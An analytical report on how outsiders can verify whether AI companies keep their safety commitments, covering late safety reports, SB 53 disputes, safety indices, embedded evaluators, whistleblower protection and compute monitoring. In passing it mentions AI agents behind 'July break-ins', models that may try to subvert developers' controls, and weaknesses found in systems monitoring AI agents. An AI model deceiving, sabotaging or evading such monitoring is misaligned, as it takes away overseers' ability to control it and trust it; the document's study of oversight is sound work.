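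If Google's account is right, it tested the model on time but published the results late, which is a failure of disclosure but not necessarily of care. Much of the dispute is about what counts as a release. Google promised the full report for the final version, but the public could already use the preview. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. By that definition, the first model card was about three weeks late and the longer report about three months late.

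OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025 without a safety report. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This defence is reasonable, since the White House pledge covered only models more powerful than the existing ones, but it leaves each developer to decide which of its models need a report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish.

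There were similar cases at other launches. OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 too short. A race to the bottom could be expected to make several companies let their documentation slip within a few months. However, the Trump administration had just rescinded its predecessor's order on AI and signalled lighter regulation, so each company might have relaxed for that reason, regardless of what the others did. If companies were copying one another, each should have slipped only after seeing a rival do so without consequences, but four cases so close together are too few to show such a sequence.

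### Changed wording and disputed promises

In April 2025 OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework covers. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company said it would instead restrict political uses through its terms of service and watch for violations after release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose, though he was glad that OpenAI had updated the document. A safety researcher outside the company defended the change on persuasion because that danger is hard to measure before release.

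The same update introduced OpenAI's competitor clause, which makes a competitive motive more believable but doesn't show that it lay behind the deletions. Better evidence came in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. This document covers "harmful manipulation", so OpenAI dropped a risk while its commitments were voluntary and took up a closely related one when rules applied to its rivals as well. A racing company would do this, but so would a careless one that wanted to obey the law. Listing a risk also doesn't show how thoroughly the company tests for it.

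In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that some safety commitments had weakened without clear justification. They argue that when a company doesn't publish a log of its changes and the reasons for them, observers can't easily tell whether it is retreating from a commitment or sensibly adapting it.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks and forbidden misleading statements about compliance. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation. The first public dispute came in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that the company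 had released it without them.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on indirect ones. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

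Whether this was defection depends partly on when OpenAI adopted the narrower reading. If staff recorded it before they knew how the model would score, they were applying the policy as they understood it, but if they adopted it afterwards, the wish to release the model may have influenced them. OpenAI explained its reading publicly in the system card released with the model, which was too late to show whether staff had adopted it before they knew the scores.

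In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, over OpenAI's Astra releases. It said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to check, since anyone can look for a published document, although people could still disagree about what counts as an assessment and when it is due. Both complaints are allegations by a campaign group, not findings by a regulator or court.

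### Departures and research output

People may leave a company's safety team because they know it is cutting corners, or because they are tired, have a better offer, or lost an internal argument that they deserved to lose. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* that OpenAI had changed the leadership of its catastrophic risk work without announcing it. A spokesperson replied that the company's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether safeguards are adequate, had been under a new head for two months.

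That reply makes a sudden collapse of oversight seem less likely, but outsiders still can't tell from it why the change happened. A former employee told Obsolete that even insiders struggled to find out what OpenAI had promised and whether it had kept those promises. A departure is more informative if the person states specific reasons and gives up something valuable, such as shares, in order to speak. It also helps to know whether safety staff leave more often than other employees, since large teams lose people every year.

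The share of a company's published research devoted to safety is a poor sign of free-riding, because companies publish so little of their other research. A complete absence of safety papers is stronger evidence if the company's leaders say they believe in the danger. Disbelief could explain why Mistral has published none, but it is a less convincing explanation for xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and the company did not return the survey in which it could have described one.

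### Scoring companies' promises

Studies that assess every company on the same questions are less likely to be skewed by the choice of a few striking cases. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

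A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments involved reporting to the public, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. Some scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, though only eight made models that produce them. Two researchers scored every company separately and at first agreed on only 76% of the answers, partly because the commitments were vague. The scores can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did, because there is no comparable measure from before they signed.

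The Seoul commitments, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, were more specific. Each signatory agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them, according to the law firm Freshfields (*Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*). When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to keep some part of the promise.

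Stelling and colleagues measured how much the published frameworks promise by scoring those of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are to be expected in a young industry, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies could therefore promise much more without inventing anything.

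This study can't show whether companies keep their word, because it scores documents rather than conduct. It does help explain why defection is hard to prove. In many frameworks, companies write that they "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate", which leaves no definite commitment to break.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table compares the results with those the institute published in December 2025.

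| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not assessed | 0.33 | – |

The average score for the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai account for the whole decline, since the changes at the other five cancel out. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, yet the first three companies' scores barely moved and Meta's rose. An overall grade can therefore hide the change that matters most for detecting defection.

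Changes to the method may also explain some of the movement. The institute added one reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, so its fall may partly reflect how little it disclosed. The institute concedes that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful and that it can't easily distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice.

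Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This gives more reason to doubt how low the grades are than to doubt the ranking, because the panel applied its views to every company. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, which customers can fit with their own safety controls and outsiders can inspect. The objection is fair for safeguards, but Mistral has not published a safety framework, which a developer of open models can still do.

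### How much a sign should change an estimate

We can use invented numbers to see how much a late safety report should worry us. Suppose 30% of firms are cutting their tests because of a rival, and 60% of those firms publish their safety reports late, compared with 30% of other firms. Out of 1,000 firms, 180 of the 300 cutting tests would publish late, as would 210 of the other 700. A late report would therefore raise the probability that a firm is cutting tests because of a rival from 30% to 46% (180 out of 390).

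Suppose we find a second sign, such as the removal of a testing requirement, that within each group is as common as the first and independent of it. It would appear at 108 of the 180 late firms that are cutting tests and 63 of the 210 that are not, which raises the estimate to 63%. The second sign raises the estimate less if it tends to accompany the first whether or not a firm is cutting tests. For example, if it appears at 80% of the late firms that are cutting tests and 60% of those that are not, the estimate rises only to 53%.

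| Evidence | Probability that the firm is cutting tests because of a rival |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Report on time | 20% |
| Report late | 46% |
| Report late, and a second news story about the same delay | 46% |
| Report late, and a second sign that often accompanies it | 53% |
| Report late, and a second, independent sign | 63% |

Warning signs are rarely independent of one another. Within about two weeks in April 2025, newspapers reported OpenAI's shorter tests, its removal of persuasion from the framework, the missing GPT-4.1 report and the change in safety leadership. A single reorganisation of safety work could have caused several of these, so they may not be four separate warnings. City AM's article and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) both repeat the Financial Times' findings, so together they count as one report.

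Evaluators also share evidence. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study. The Midas Project assessed the Seoul commitments and also made both allegations under SB 53. Agreement among these groups is therefore weaker evidence than if each had worked independently.

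An observer who checks enough signs will also find at least one at most innocent firms. If six independent signs each appear at 30% of innocent firms, 88% of those firms show at least one. A fair assessment must therefore also count the absent signs. If all six are as informative as the late report, finding three and ruling out the other three raises the estimate only from 30% to 39%, while finding four and ruling out the other two raises it to 69%.

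How strong the evidence must be depends on how it will be used. If a suspicion has an estimated 63% chance of being correct, a regulator has good reason to ask for the company's test records, since asking does little harm if the company is innocent. But a rival would have poor grounds for dropping its own precautions in response, because it would be retaliating against an innocent company more than one time in three.

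## Checking from inside companies and across borders

An inspector with access to a company's records could settle many questions that public evidence leaves open, such as how capable the company's unreleased models are, how it uses them internally, and whether it has cut its safety work.

### The gap between internal and public models

Outsiders usually learn what a model can do only when the company releases it. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and releases each one two months later. Half the time, its best internal model is one generation ahead of its public one. If the delay is five months, the internal model is always at least one generation ahead, and a quarter of the time it is two ahead.

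Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, but nobody has published a measurement of the gap that outsiders could check. The closest attempt, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

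Dangerous behaviour can also appear long before a model is released. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on a company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use.

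Inspectors have found weaknesses in that monitoring. METR lists two three-week exercises, which it reported in March 2026 for Anthropic and in October for OpenAI. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the companies' AI agents. When its exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, but it now is. Readers could hardly have learned of this gap from OpenAI's system cards.

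### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access, as the first step of chief executive Dario Amodei's pacing plan. Amodei wanted the evaluators to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models.

Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

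Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it alone decides whether something falls into one. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have also given it free access to their models.

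Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, work for a regulator. They can demand documents, and the regulator can order a bank to change its behaviour. The regulator keeps most of their findings confidential, whereas embedded evaluators can tell the public much more. But embedded evaluators can't compel a company to do anything, and the company that invited them could ask them to leave.

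OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving four organisations, which it describes in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | What it plans to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | An assessment of that run, and probably another of the monitoring systems |
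| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire | The model's internal computations during training | Advice mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published lessons |

The evaluators can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring records when necessary for an assessment. Those who handle sensitive material must work in OpenAI's offices on company devices, according to *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. OpenAI may redact confidential information from the public reports, but its board's safety and security committee can read the full versions.

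Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses to attest.

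The visits are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) allots four months to its team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. That may be long enough to judge one training run, but not to see whether the company takes less care whenever a rival catches up.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI promised outside audits or evaluations when they signed the White House accord, but they do not appear to have embedded any outsiders. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Hassabis has proposed an American-led standards body for testing models, while Musk wants leading American and Chinese developers to test one another's models before release. Rivals would have little reason to go easy on each other, but tests just before release would miss what happens during development.

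### Outside reviews of risk reports

A company can also write its own account of the risks and have an outsider review it. Anthropic plans to have at least one "disinterested" expert do this for models that cross its threshold for automated research. For a pilot review in October 2025, it gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. A reviewer can test the company's reasoning this way, but depends on the company for complete and accurate material.

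METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic's next report that the risk from its July models was low, even though METR thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviews like these are useful because they assess whether a model is safe separately from whether the company has shown that it is.

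### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, which the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This duty is the most relevant to hidden models, but developers write the assessments themselves and the public doesn't see the summaries.

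New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report on a new model's risks and safeguards by the time they put it on the European market, so a model that a company keeps to itself may fall outside this duty. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model to test it, whereas the two American laws rely on what developers report.

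These duties are better suited to catching accidents than a gradual decline in care. A developer that halves its testing time has no incident to report. Under SB 53 it must publish and justify any significant change to its safety framework within 30 days, but it can shorten its tests without changing the framework if the framework doesn't say how long they should last.

A law requiring embedded evaluators would fill part of this gap. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require them. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

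### Employees who speak up

An employee may notice a cut in testing that no evaluator thought to look for. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, but cutting tests is often legal. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

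However, this protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team might not qualify, and most contractors wouldn't. Visiting evaluators probably wouldn't either, since they work for someone else. European law protects more people, including contractors, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of violations of the EU's AI Act.

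Whistleblowing works best against violations that many people know about. If each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 23% with five people and 64% with twenty. Contracts can lower those odds. In 2024 OpenAI had to release former employees from agreements under which they could have lost vested shares for criticising the company.

### Monitoring computing power between states

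Governments can't rely on these methods alone to check that other states are keeping an agreement, because a state that wanted to cheat could order its companies and evaluators to keep quiet. Chips and power supplies are harder to hide. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a system in which inspectors would keep track of advanced chips, and the chips would be made to save occasional snapshots of the model they were training. Inspectors would compare the snapshots with the developer's records, and could rerun short segments of the training to check that the records were genuine.

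We can estimate how much hardware and power a violation would require. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in practice. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size at which SB 53 begins to apply, would need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts, enough electricity for a small city. A run one tenth as large would draw about 4 megawatts and be much less conspicuous.

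| Method | What inspectors compare | Violation it could catch | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large buildings and electricity use with declared sites | An undeclared site drawing tens of megawatts | Small sites; what the chips are doing |
| Chip counts | Serial numbers with sales records | 1% of declared chips missing, with a 95% chance of detection after 300 random checks | Chips sold before the counting began |
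| Inspection of data centres | Equipment and connections with what the operator declared | Undeclared expansion or a different kind of chip | Access without exposing customers' data |
| Records of training runs | Snapshots and logs with the declared run | A prohibited run, or a large block of unexplained chip time | Reliable, tamper-resistant equipment; telling research from customer use |

Random checks become much less effective when fewer chips are missing. If 0.1% of the declared chips are missing, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one that is, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 checks. Undeclared chips are a separate problem. *AI 2040* assumes that inspectors would miss 1.5% of existing chips. In a world with ten million chips like the H100, that would be 150,000 chips, enough for five simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. That could still be too few to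 overtake a country with millions of chips.

Limits based on computing power also become outdated. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by two thirds each year, a run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,200 in two years. The inspectors would then have to find much smaller violations or keep lowering the limit.

### Which checks reveal which behaviour

| Behaviour | Most useful checks | Evidence to look for | What stays hard to judge |
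|---|---|---|---|
| Secret speed-up | Embedded evaluators; records of computing power between states | When researchers began using a new model, and how much chip time went to research | Progress from better ideas |
| Cut in testing | Embedded evaluators and employees | Test logs, staff hours, and dated reasons for dropping a test | Whether a faster test is as good |
| Failure to contribute to safety | Audits of spending, staff and computing power | Resources for safety compared with what the company promised | Which work counts as safety, and what the company would do if others did less |

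Checks are easiest when a company makes a precise claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute developers' specific safety claims. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research would suit this approach, because evaluators should be able to tell from usage logs whether the company kept it. They could likewise use dated internal documents to find out when OpenAI adopted the reading of its safety framework that it used for GPT-5.3-Codex.

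A general speed limit would be harder to check, even from inside a company. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, so it could not have shown whether the company was obeying a limit of 1.5.

### Capture, secrecy and late results

Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may start to adopt its views. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Regulators can move examiners between banks to limit this, and OpenAI's pilot includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Goodfire still looks less independent than the others. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

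METR's record counts against the strongest version of this worry, because Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months after METR published an unfavourable review. But a company under more pressure might choose a gentler evaluator next time. Paying evaluators from a compulsory levy and guaranteeing their access for a fixed term would make that harder. Funding would not be a serious obstacle, because the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months equals about eight hours of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate.

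Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the same facts can help the public judge a company and help its rivals catch up. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to keep out information that could "accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one. Evaluators can publish a conclusion without the evidence and explain how much the missing evidence matters, as METR did. But the company decides what to remove, so an independent arbiter with access to the full report should settle disputes.

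Even an honest and complete check can come too late. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, 16 weeks after the date the company's report covered, and by then the company may have been using a successor. Embedded evaluators can report sooner because they see a model during training, but they cannot stop it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies have to fix the problems it finds. A law could bar developers from using a model internally until they had fixed those problems. Without such a law, prompt reports would still help developers that have promised to match one another's precautions.
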